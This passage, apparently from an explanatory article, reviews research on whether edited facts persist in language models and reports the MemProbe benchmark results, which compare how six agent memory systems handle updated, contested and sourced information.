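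The false fact may fade too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that the success rate of 1,000 edits to a Llama 2 model fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after training on unrelated material. This resembles Windschitl's experiments, where the interference between similar faces wore off, but a model that stops giving the false answer has not necessarily gone back to the true one. By contrast, when Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that left out the countries concerned, its false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

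### Agents that keep notes

An agent's notes are much easier to examine than weights, because anyone with access can open the file. They enter the model's prompt as text, so a false note works like the false sentence about Poland, except that it can reappear in every later session. If the agent has deleted the true note and no other copy exists, no retrieval cue can recover it.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, adapted psychologists' experiments to study memory in AI agents. Their test, MemProbe, consists of 56 invented histories. In each one, a conversation establishes a fact, and later sessions challenge or update it. The agent then answers questions about the current value, the previous value and where the information came from.

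A quarter of the histories follow Loftus's design, with later information from sources that deserve different amounts of trust. For example, a user's correction should change the notes, but a rumour should not. The other histories draw on experiments with competing word pairs, on the effects of repetition, and on reconsolidation.

Unlike the witness in a typical misinformation experiment, an agent should sometimes accept the later version. Ding and Wu therefore scored systems separately on histories where they should update a value and histories where they should keep the old one. A-MEM scored 91.1% on updating and 85.7% on keeping. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, scored 28.6% and 54.5%, so overwriting too readily was not its only problem.

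Each of the six systems kept its own notes, but the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the notes and answered the questions. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers, and the last two show the number of errors on questions about the source.

| System | All questions | Previous value | Source | Source missing from retrieved notes | Source present but misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
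| A-MEM | 88.4 | 100 | 64.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 96 | 64.5 | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 65.2 | 68 | 46.8 | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 96 | 41.9 | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 89 | 33.9 | 13 | 9 |
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 71 | 17.7 | 20 | 7 |
| Full record | 88.8 | 100 | 66.1 | | |

LangMem and Graphiti had similar overall scores but different strengths. Graphiti recovered the previous value 96.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% for LangMem. LangMem gave the current value 80.4% of the time, compared with 66.1% for Graphiti. LangMem consolidates its notes aggressively and loses some of their history, which is close to replacement. Graphiti usually keeps the old value but has more trouble identifying the current one, which resembles retrieval competition.

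### Missing information and misread information

The systems did worst on questions about the source, which asked who had supplied a value or whether a conflicting value had been accepted. A wrong answer could mean that the notes no longer recorded who had supplied a value, or that Gemini failed to use that record. Ding and Wu distinguished between these possibilities in two ways.

First, they gave Gemini the full record of each history instead of a system's notes. It answered 66.1% of the source questions correctly, so about a third were too hard for it even with nothing missing. With Mem0's notes, it answered only 17.7% correctly. Gemini was the reader both times, so the difference must have come from the notes.

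Second, they checked by hand whether the source appeared in the notes given to Gemini for each error on the source questions. Misreadings were nearly equal across all six systems, at six to nine each, while errors from missing information ranged from one for Cognee to 20 for Mem0. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a weaker reader, Qwen3-32B, most overall scores fell but the ranking barely changed.

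Psychologists can rarely make this separation. They can change the question or the instructions, but they can't transfer one person's stored memory to another and test whether the second person does better.

Still, some of the losses that Ding and Wu call "storage-side" may be retrieval failures. Their criterion was whether the information appeared in the notes the system had *retrieved*. A source could be in the database but absent from those notes because the search missed it, and a better search could fix that.

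Another of their experiments shows that this can happen. They stored complete sessions, so nothing was lost, and used an ordinary search to choose which ones Gemini would read. In some histories, the news that a value had changed was in one session and the new value was in another. For these histories, Gemini gave the correct current value only 8.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% when the researchers selected the relevant sessions for it.
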